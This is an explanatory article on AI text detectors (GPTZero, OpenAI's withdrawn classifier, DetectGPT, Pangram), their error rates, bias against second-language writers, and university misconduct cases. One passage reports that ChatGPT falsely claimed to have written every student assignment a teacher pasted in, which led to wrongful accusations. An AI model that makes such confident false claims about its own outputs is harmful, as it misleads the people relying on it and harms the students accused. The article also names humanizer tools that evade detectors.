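# AI text detectors such as GPTZero and DetectGPT, compared with watermarking

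## How GPTZero, OpenAI's classifier and DetectGPT judge a text

AI text detection is the attempt to determine whether a person or a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote a given text. Teachers checking essays and editors checking submitted articles usually have only the finished text to go on. Post-hoc detectors judge the wording of that text and need no help from the company whose model may have written it. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in word choice, which the model leaves as it writes and which someone with the right key can look for later. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call watermarking "preemptive" detection because only someone with full control of the model can do it.

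Three post-hoc detectors from 2023 cover the main ways of judging wording. GPTZero began as a student's app that measured how predictable a text was. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained a classifier on examples of human and machine writing. DetectGPT, from a group at Stanford, made many slightly reworded versions of a text and measured how the changes affected its predictability.

### Predictability, thresholds and error rates

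A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from that distribution. It can also process text it didn't write, such as a student's essay, and compute the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole text. That number is tiny for anything longer than a sentence, so researchers use its logarithm, the log probability. Log probabilities are negative, and the closer one is to zero, the more predictable the text is to that model.

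Perplexity puts the same information on a per-token scale, so that long and short texts become comparable. For a text of L tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × sum of log p(token | tokens before it) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, the perplexity is about 14. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step of the first phrase and among fourteen at each step of the second. Low perplexity means the wording is predictable to the model. Language models mostly produce text with low perplexity, while people choose less likely words more often, and much of post-hoc detection tries to exploit that difference.

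A detector reduces its measurements to a score and labels a text AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a detector's maker can advertise almost any value for one by accepting a worse value for the other.

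To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often has no correlation with the true positive rate when the false positive rate must stay below 1%. A teacher who might accuse someone based on a score needs a false positive rate at least that low.

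### GPTZero

Edward Tian, a computer science student at Princeton, was writing a thesis on AI detection when ChatGPT came out in late November 2022. He coded GPTZero over the winter break and announced a test version on 2 January 2023, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero*. Bowman (2023) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay*, that more than 30,000 people tried it within a week and the app crashed.

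That first version relied on two numbers, one of which was perplexity. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero estimated it with a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, regardless of which model might have written the text. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". Perplexity stays low if the next word is "assistant" but jumps if it is "potato", which makes it more likely that a person wrote the sentence. Tian's rule of thumb is that a perplexity above 85 more likely than not indicates a human source, though Tian concedes that there is no absolute scale.

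The other number, "burstiness", is the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence, which GPTZero computed as a standard deviation. In an invented example, four sentences with perplexities of 20, 110, 45 and 85 have a standard deviation of about 40, while four with perplexities of 28, 32, 30 and 30 have a standard deviation below 2. The idea was that anyone can write one machine-like sentence by accident, but people rarely write a whole page of them, whereas a model chooses words by the same rule throughout.

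Raw perplexity is a flawed measure of AI authorship because a detector has the text but not the prompt that produced it. Hans and colleagues named this the capybara problem, after asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer was predictable given the prompt, but without it "capybara" and "astrophysicist" were an improbable pair, and the language model Falcon gave the passage a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine writing. GPTZero gave a 49.71% chance of AI authorship, close to even odds. Detectors can also mistake a person's plain, formulaic prose for machine writing, since a predictable continuation such as "4, 5, 6" has very low perplexity whoever wrote it.

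GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, according to its July 2026 help page, *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* Before that, the two measures had for a time formed one of seven "indicators", alongside text search and a neural network. The company's technical report, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes their replacement, a deep neural network that learns from labelled examples instead of applying a formula. The company gathers public collections of human and AI text and generates more with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-source developers. It removes accidental giveaways such as formatting, which the network might otherwise learn instead of features of the writing. It also trains the network on AI texts that have gone through paraphrasing tools, to make the detector harder to evade. When users dispute results, staff group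 the complaints to see which kinds of document the detector handles badly.

GPTZero's network gives the probabilities that a document is human, AI or mixed. With only two classes, a score of 50% could mean that a machine certainly wrote half the text, or that there is a 50% chance it wrote all of it. The mixed class removes this ambiguity. The network also scores each sentence, and it is trained on both tasks together by minimizing the document error plus a weighted sentence error. A final step adjusts the document probabilities to reduce false positives.

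Adam and colleagues include a subclass called "polished" under the AI heading, for human drafts that a language model has tidied for grammar, spelling or clarity. They leave very lightly edited drafts out of the training examples for this subclass to lower the risk of mislabelling human work. A student who writes an essay unaided and then has a chatbot clean it up thoroughly can still expect the top-level result to be "AI", with "polished" as the subclass.

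A trained network is also harder to inspect than a perplexity score, and GPTZero keeps its architecture secret. One feature does estimate how far each sentence pushes the document towards an AI verdict. The company says the current version, GPTZero 5.0, uses the same approach, with the same three classes and sentence-by-sentence scores, and claims error rates well under 1%. It still advises customers to treat a result as "a conversation starter, and not as the final verdict". The former student project now has more than 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which also reports that Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed in June 2026 to buy it.

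### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI used a trained classifier from the start. It released the tool on 31 January 2023, four weeks after Tian's app, and described its training in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). OpenAI fine-tuned a language model, meaning that it trained the model further for this one job, on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. The human texts came from sources that the company believed to be human, including data it had used to train earlier models and answers that people had written to users' prompts. OpenAI split each human text into a prompt and a response, then had its own and other organisations' models respond to the same prompt. Pairing by topic keeps the classifier from associating certain subjects with AI, so it has to learn from differences in how the responses are written.

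OpenAI published the classifier's results at launch, and they were poor. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. This was better than chance, since flagging 9% of all texts at random would have caught only 9% of the AI-written ones. The 9% false positive rate is the more worrying figure because OpenAI had set a high threshold for the public version, which marked a text as likely AI-written only when the classifier's confidence was very high.

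OpenAI called its classifier "very unreliable" on texts of fewer than 1,000 characters, advised against using it for languages other than English, and warned that it was unreliable on computer code. No detector can tell whether a person or an AI wrote certain texts, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is always the same. Editing an AI text could get it past the classifier. OpenAI could retrain the classifier on successful evasions, but did not know whether detectors would have the advantage in the long run. It also warned that a neural classifier can be extremely confident and wrong on writing unlike its training data, so even a high score can be wrong about a writer with an unusual style. OpenAI told users not to make the tool their main basis for a decision.

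OpenAI withdrew its classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, citing "its low rate of accuracy". It said that it was researching better ways to establish where a text comes from. It had already been working on one of these, a text watermark, before it released the classifier. Scott Aaronson, an OpenAI researcher and one of the classifier's four named authors, revealed that work in December 2022, according to Bowman's report of 9 January 2023.

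### DetectGPT

Trained classifiers learn from examples, and their makers have to find new ones whenever models or subjects change. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that needs no training. It uses a particular model's own probabilities to judge whether that model wrote a passage. The hypothesis is that a model's wording is close to the most probable wording available to it, so almost any small change should make the passage less probable to the model. People don't choose their words by the model's probabilities, so a small change to a passage written by a person may make it more or less probable.

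The procedure runs as follows:

1. Blank out random two-word spans of the passage until about 15% of the words are gone.
2. Have T5, a separate model that can fill gaps in text, put new words in the blanks. Go back to the original and repeat, to get (in the main experiments) 100 slightly different rewrites.
3. Compute the log probability of the original and of each rewrite under the suspected model.
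4. Subtract the rewrites' average log probability from the original's.
5. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, and call the passage machine-written if the quotient exceeds a threshold.

The quantity in step 4 is the perturbation discrepancy. With x for the passage, p for the suspected model and x̃ for a rewrite that T5 produces:

d(x) = log p(x) − E[ log p(x̃) ]

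where E stands for the average over possible rewrites. Dividing by the standard deviation is a refinement, which typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC.

An example with invented numbers and only five rewrites per passage shows how the test can disagree with plain predictability:

| | Passage A (a model wrote it) | Passage B (a person wrote it) |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the original | −120 | −110 |
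| Log probabilities of the rewrites | −128, −131, −126, −133, −127 | −107, −114, −109, −113, −112 |
| Average of the rewrites | −129 | −111 |
| Perturbation discrepancy | 9 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the rewrites | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Final score | 3.1 | 0.3 |

If the two passages are equally long, passage B is more predictable, and a detector that used only log probability would wrongly flag it as machine-written. DetectGPT with a threshold of 1 classifies both passages correctly. Every rewrite of passage A is less probable than the original, while two of the five rewrites of passage B are more probable.

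Mitchell and colleagues describe the discrepancy as a measure of curvature. If log probability is the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points are passages with nearly the same meaning, a passage on a hilltop is higher than the average of its neighbours. On an even slope, the higher and lower neighbours cancel out, so their average equals the passage's own height. In one dimension, the usual approximation to the second derivative of a function f is f(x+1) + f(x−1) − 2f(x). Half of that, with the sign reversed, is f(x) minus the average of its two neighbours, which has the same form as the perturbation discrepancy. In many dimensions, an average over random directions does the same for the sum of the second derivatives along all the axes (the trace of the Hessian matrix). A large positive discrepancy therefore means that the curvature is strongly negative and the passage is near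 a local peak of the model's log probability.

The argument holds only if the rewrites are sensible. If random words fill the gaps, the log probability of any passage drops, including one written by a person, and the contrast disappears. Mitchell and colleagues found that random filling performed poorly and that larger versions of T5 gave better detection than small ones. They also note that a model that imitates people imperfectly in effect watermarks its own text, because it is biased towards one phrasing among many that a human reader would find equally good.

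DetectGPT's results were strong for early 2023. The main test mixed equal numbers of human-written news articles and articles generated by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training. Its advantage depended on the material. On Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, it scored 0.79 for the same model, against 0.76 for the best rival. On short stories it scored 0.93 and the best rival 0.95, the only one of 15 pairings of model and dataset in which a rival did better. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 even when nearly a quarter of a machine-written text was replaced.

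The comparison with trained classifiers was closer. Mitchell and colleagues ran DetectGPT against detectors that OpenAI had trained on millions of samples of GPT-2 output. On text from two models of 175 billion parameters, the average AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.83 for DetectGPT and 0.82 for the better classifier. The classifier did better on GPT-3's news articles, scoring 0.92 to DetectGPT's 0.84, but classifiers of this kind failed completely on German text, where DetectGPT's performance barely dropped. AUROC doesn't measure how many AI texts DetectGPT would catch at a false positive rate that a school could accept.

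DetectGPT was hard to use in practice because it needs the suspected model's log probabilities, which OpenAI made available for GPT-3 but not for ChatGPT, the model teachers were asking about. A tester can substitute another model's probabilities, but this reduces accuracy. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured an average AUROC of 0.96 for DetectGPT on text from five open models whose probabilities they had, and 0.72 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, for which they had to use another model's probabilities. The method was also slow because it rewrites each passage about a hundred times and scores each rewrite separately. In Bao and colleagues' speed test on news articles from the five open models, DetectGPT took about 22 hours.

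Their Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with alternatives that a model might have put in the same place, leaving the rest of the passage fixed. It needs only one scoring run, so the same test takes about four minutes. Binoculars, built by Hans and colleagues, uses no rewrites. It divides the text's log perplexity under one model by a measure of how unlikely a closely related model's predictions are under the first. This corrects for odd prompts such as the one about the capybara.

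## The case against accusing writers on a detector's score

Critics of post-hoc detectors worry most about honest writers. A student whose own essay is wrongly flagged may face a misconduct hearing with little to offer in defence except a denial, whereas a missed AI-written essay earns a student an undeserved grade. The best-known evidence that false flags can be common, and far more common for some groups than others, dates from spring 2023.

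### Second-language writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on two sets of essays. The first set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. The second was 88 essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14), from a dataset released in 2012. The detectors included GPTZero, Originality.AI, ZeroGPT and an OpenAI tool for spotting GPT-2 text, which predates the classifier that OpenAI withdrew in July 2023.

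The seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61.22% on the TOEFL essays and 5.19% on the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays as AI-written, and at least one flagged 89. A teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged an essay could have accused almost every TOEFL writer.

The likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and simpler sentence structures. Such prose has low perplexity, which many detectors of the time treated as a sign of AI. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted for a 2023 machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by researchers in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity,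 even when reviewers had rated the papers similarly. That difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.033), and a researcher's country is a rough guide to their first language.

To test the explanation, the group asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, then ran the detectors again. The average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, and the number of essays that all seven detectors flagged fell from 18 to one. They also asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and their false positive rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

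The TOEFL result is hard to explain any other way, because the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays after ChatGPT had helped write them. The American result is more ambiguous. ChatGPT had rewritten those essays too, so some of the new flags may have been correct.

The same weakness helps people who cheat. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, then asked it to rewrite them in more literary language. Detection rates dropped from as high as 100% to at most 13%. These detectors were therefore more likely to flag a student who wrote plainly and honestly in a second language than one who submitted ChatGPT's work after a second prompt.

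The study has clear limits, several of them stated in the paper. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. The two groups of writers differed in age, topic and source as well as first language, so the gap between 61% and 5% can't be attributed to language alone. The vocabulary experiment partly answers this objection, since it compares essays with rewritten versions of the same essays. But the 61% figure describes seven tools on one day in March 2023, months before GPTZero stopped using perplexity, and it should not be quoted as the error rate of current detectors. Liang (2026) still argues that institutions introduce systematic bias when they adopt detectors, in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a dissertation that restates the 2023 study as a chapter.

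### How most flags can be wrong

A teacher can't work out from the false positive rate alone how many flagged essays are honest. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all the essays that AI really wrote. With b for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the true positive rate:

share of flags that are wrong = FPR × (1 − b) / [ FPR × (1 − b) + TPR × b ]

Suppose a school runs OpenAI's classifier, which has a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%, on 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The classifier flags 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the 900 human-written ones, so about three in four of its 107 flags are wrong.

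With a better detector, the problem is smaller but still depends on the base rate. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that staff at the Canadian university avoid detectors, repeats an example from *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026). The imaginary detector in the example catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table gives the share of each detector's flags that would be wrong.

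| Share of essays that AI wrote | OpenAI's classifier (26% and 9%) | Imaginary detector (90% and 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 52% |
| 10% | 76% | 9% |
| 50% | 26% | 1% |

Schools rarely know the base rate of AI writing in the essays they receive. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which 94% of UK undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work, while 12% put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. The base rate therefore depends heavily on what a university counts as AI writing. These figures are also shares of students, and the share of essays could be quite different.

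An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of students. Suppose a class hands in 100 honest essays, 20 of them by second-language writers. At the two rates from Liang and colleagues, the detector would wrongly flag about 12 of those 20 essays and about 4 of the other 80. The second-language writers would receive about three-quarters of the false accusations, though they wrote only a fifth of the essays.

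The risk of a false flag also grows over a degree. If a student wrote 40 essays without AI and each had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 33%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some of them would be flagged several times.

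OpenAI's classifier was not unusually bad for its time. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 tools. Under one of its scoring methods, OpenAI's classifier ranked ninth with 68%, the same score as GPTZero, while DetectGPT scored 63%. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, came first with 81%. No tool averaged 80% or more across all the scoring methods.

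These totals combine two kinds of mistake, flagging human writing and missing AI writing, which affect students very differently. Turnitin received full marks on human-written texts and on human texts that software had translated into English, but only 37% of the available points on AI texts that a paraphrasing tool had reworded. GPTZero earned 71% on human-written texts and 42% on translated ones, so it was much more likely to lead a teacher to suspect an innocent student. The test used a small set of documents and the tools of early 2023, and is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that even then AI detectors varied too much for one error rate to describe them all.

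### Checking a score

A plagiarism checker points to a source that the teacher and the student can both read, but nobody can check a post-hoc detector's score against the text's true origin. Bassett and colleagues make this their main objection. They argue that spam filters and medical tests also give probabilities, but people can check those results independently, whereas nothing outside a flagged essay conclusively settles who wrote it. They conclude that a score cannot meet the balance of probabilities, the standard of proof that misconduct cases require.

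Developers measure error rates on texts of known origin, but those rates may not hold for current students. Turnitin tested its detector on 700,000 papers from before 2019. Students now read a lot of AI-written prose, and Bassett and colleagues expect them to pick up some of its habits in their own writing. If this happens, false positive rates measured on old essays will be too low.

After a detector flags an essay, teachers often look for supporting evidence, such as em dashes, lists or the word "delve". Models learned these features from human writing, so finding them in a student's essay is weak evidence that a model wrote it. A teacher who already suspects the student is also likely to notice them selectively. Bassett and colleagues also reject comparisons with a student's earlier work, since writing changes with practice, topic and stress. They make an exception for invented references,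 which are misconduct whether the student or a model invented them.

Another common check is to run the essay through several detectors, which Bassett and colleagues compare to polling phrenologists. The TOEFL results support them. The seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61%, so if their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged at most about three of the 91 essays. They all flagged 18, which suggests that they largely made the same mistakes about the same writers. A second or third detector's result therefore adds much less evidence than it appears to.

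The argument by Bassett and colleagues is weaker on confessions. They point out that a student may confess under pressure, and that a confession does not prove that the detector works in general. But a voluntary, detailed admission is still good evidence in that student's case. Drafts and version history can also help establish who wrote a document, as Do argues.

A score does have some statistical value. With the imaginary detector and a base rate of 10%, 91% of flagged essays are AI-written, which is well past the balance of probabilities. But a disciplinary panel doesn't know the base rate in the class or the detector's error rate for writers like the student in front of it, and a score of "91% AI" doesn't supply either number.

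### Accusations in universities

One of the first widely reported mass accusations relied on ChatGPT itself rather than a purpose-built detector. In May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught agriculture at Texas A&M University–Commerce, pasted students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), Mumm emailed the class that ChatGPT had claimed to have written every one, and that students would receive an "X" in the course. ChatGPT cannot recognise its own output this way, so its answers were not evidence of authorship.

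A viral Reddit post claimed that Mumm had failed the entire class and kept the students from graduating. Texas A&M University-Commerce denied both claims. Some students received a temporary grade of "X", for incomplete, while Mumm looked into their work. The university said that it had since cleared several of them, that one had admitted using ChatGPT, and that several others had chosen to write a new assignment. As part of its response, the university also planned to adopt detection tools. The case is better evidence of how readily a teacher may trust a program's output than of how often detectors are wrong.

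Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Turnitin had added the detector to its product that April with less than a day's notice and, at first, no way to turn it off. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the university applied the company's claimed false positive rate of 1% to the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin in 2022, and estimated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them if it had existed then. The university also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed account of how the tool worked, and cited evidence of bias against non-native speakers. It advised teachers to compare a suspicious essay with the student's other work, which is one of the methods that Bassett and colleagues reject.

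Washington State University also cancelled Turnitin's AI detector, in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, vice provost Davis (2026) told instructors that 33% of the university's hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 had ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only a detector's result. Some of those students may have used AI, but the board lacked the evidence to find against them. Davis also estimated that a 1% error rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments that Turnitin analysed in autumn 2024. Like Vanderbilt's estimate, this treats every paper as human-written, so it is somewhat too high for any given error rate.

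One accusation led to a court ruling. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a course on world civilization. Newby is autistic and had help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it a zero and reported a violation. Newby denied using AI to write it and submitted results his parents had obtained from two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The professor wrote in the report that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct grammar or generate text, so part of the dispute was about what counted as AI writing.

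Adelphi ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Adelphi rejected the appeal. On 28 January 2026 a New York trial court annulled the violation and told Adelphi to clear Newby's record (*Newby v. Adelphi University*, FindLaw). Judge Randy Sue Marber held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, leaving it "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and let the officer who issued the finding decide the appeal.

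The decision in Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi contains no finding that he hadn't used AI to cheat, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* says it does. It also doesn't rule on Turnitin's accuracy. Adelphi called the tool "reliable, accurate and an important tool" in its court filings, Newsday reported, and said that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and on his experience of grading thousands of papers. The ruling means that a university can lose in court if its process is unfair, even when the detector gives the highest possible score, but it gives other courts little help in deciding how much weight to give that score.

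Students also continue to win internal appeals. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, October 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student overturned an F for allegedly AI-generated work.

### A score as the start of a conversation

Many universities now bar or discourage teachers from treating a detector's score as proof, though they disagree about whether to keep the software. The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites the cost and the university's own tests, in which the tool more than once rated human writing as 100% AI-generated. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, asked nine South African universities about their practice. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never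 started, and many said a result could not be conclusive evidence of misconduct. Syracuse University's *Detecting AI Created Content* forbids staff to bring a case on a detector's result alone. UW-Whitewater (2026), a Wisconsin university that still considers Turnitin's detector useful, calls its output "one data point" and requires several forms of evidence, along with a conversation with the student or documentation.

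The companies give much the same advice. When OpenAI released its classifier, Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment, said it would "be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023). Turnitin warns in documentation quoted by Mount Royal University that its detector should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Since July 2024 it has shown an asterisk instead of a number for scores under 20%, because false positives are more common there. GPTZero calls its result a conversation starter. On this view, the cases above are failures of procedure. A teacher who sees a high score should ask the student about the essay and look at the drafts, so that a false positive leads to an awkward meeting for an honest student rather than a lower grade.

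This is a reasonable reply, and it greatly reduces the harm when teachers follow it, but some don't. At Washington State, a third of the AI cases had reached a hearing with no evidence beyond the detector's result. Newby's professor did not meet him to discuss the essay until three days after giving it a zero, and filed the violation report the same day. Mount Royal University says routine scanning makes teachers more suspicious and students more defensive even when a score leads only to a talk. If 10% of students used AI, OpenAI's 2023 figures imply that a school would hold 81 of those talks with honest students for every 26 with students who had used it.

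Removing the software doesn't stop teachers from suspecting students. Davis notes that even people skilled at recognising AI writing can have false positive rates of 4% or more, higher than the 1–2% Turnitin claims for its detector. Washington State's faculty also complained about losing the tool mid-semester with very little warning, according to WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Davis advised them to redesign assignments so that students do some of the work under secure conditions, which takes far more of a teacher's time than reading a score.

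## The case that newer detectors are reliable enough

Defenders of post-hoc detectors accept most of the 2023 results but say those results show flaws in particular tools, which better ones have since overtaken. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call the earlier independent studies out of date because they tested tools with "antiquated techniques". Pangram, the detector that does best in most of the recent tests below, is a trained neural classifier that doesn't use perplexity. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram's developer credits its low false positive rate to repeated "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and training it further on them.

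### A comparison of four detectors

Jabarian and Imas, both at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Just over half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in length and content. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an open-source detector that OpenAI had made by training the language model RoBERTa to spot GPT-2's output.

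Across all pairings of model and genre, the AUROC ranged from 0.998 to 1 for Pangram, 0.984 to 1 for Originality.ai and 0.960 to 1 for GPTZero. RoBERTa's ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, so in some genres it was worse than guessing.

To compare error rates, Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that maximized its true positive rate minus its false positive rate in each genre. These were the resulting false positive rates:

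| Genre (human passages) | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels (1,000) | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 53% |
| News (300) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Blogs (200) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Amazon reviews (200) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |
| Résumés (192) | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |

At the same thresholds, Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI passages in any pairing, Originality.ai at most 5% and GPTZero at most 7%. RoBERTa, an older detector, did badly on texts that these newer ones handled well, which supports the defenders' argument.

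Passages of under 50 words were harder to classify. Depending on the genre, Pangram's false positive rate on them was between 0% and 2.5%, and GPTZero's was between 0% and 3.3%. The lowest AUROC was 0.96 for Pangram and 0.78 for GPTZero, both on news passages by Claude Opus 4. Pangram missed 22% of these passages and GPTZero missed 44%, but judging from the percentages, there were only nine of them. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this test because it did not score some of the short texts.

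The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a humanizer that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. Pangram still missed at most 5% of these passages in any pairing, while Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas argue that an institution should first choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, then adjust each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compare how much AI text the detectors still catch. A cap of 0.5% on this corpus allows about ten wrongly flagged passages out of 1,992. The table gives the share of AI passages that each detector missed, from the easiest of the four models to the hardest.

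| Detector | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–3% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero jumps from catching nothing to catching nearly everything because of how its scores are distributed. It flagged the same 0.71% of human passages, about 14 of them, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. Those passages evidently scored near the maximum, so GPTZero could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. A school that could accept a false positive rate of 0.71% would find GPTZero almost as good as Pangram on this material.

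A threshold that caps the rate of false flags on one kind of writing may not do so on another. A school would need to set its own threshold using many essays written by similar students before ChatGPT. At a false-flag rate of 0.5%, 200 old essays would produce about one false flag, which is too few to set the threshold precisely.

### How far the results carry

The corpus contained no student essays and no set of texts by second-language writers, so it left out the people a false flag could harm most. The human texts were all public, so the detectors' makers may have trained on some of them, which would make the false positive rates look too low. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, some of them with no full stops. These are easier to tell from a 2025 chatbot's prose than a student's essay is from a chatbot's essay on the same question. Some of the AI texts were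 also easy to identify, such as a short "news" passage that Jabarian and Imas print as an example, in which Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke.

The thresholds behind the table of false positive rates have another flaw, because Jabarian and Imas tuned them on the same texts they then scored. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and no user could have known these values in advance. The results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 largely remove this concern. At that threshold, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero missed 0.3% to 3%. Originality.ai's results worsened most without tuning, and it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

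Pangram claims a false positive rate of one in 24,000, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). The study is compatible with that rate, but its 1,992 passages are far too few to confirm it. Even with no false positives in a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or about one in 660.

Epoch AI ran a similar test with the detector versions available in June 2026 and newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Its 495 human passages came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and all predated ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, a false positive rate of 10% in that genre. When the models wrote from a simple prompt, no detector missed more than two of 297 passages.

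The detectors did worse when Epoch AI showed the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, each detector missed about a quarter or more. *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026) reports that a mixed editing strategy let up to 88% of AI-generated content escape detection, and concludes that current tools are inadequate for high-stakes assessment. These misses don't make false accusations against honest writers more likely, but a school that relies on detectors will mostly catch the students who make the least effort to hide their use of AI.

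A good result for Pangram or GPTZero is also weak evidence that other detectors work. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, tested five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Pangram and Grammarly's detector made no mistakes, while Sidekicker rated every article as mostly AI-generated. Ten articles are too few to rank the good detectors, but enough to show that Sidekicker was too unreliable to use.

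### Second-language writers since 2023

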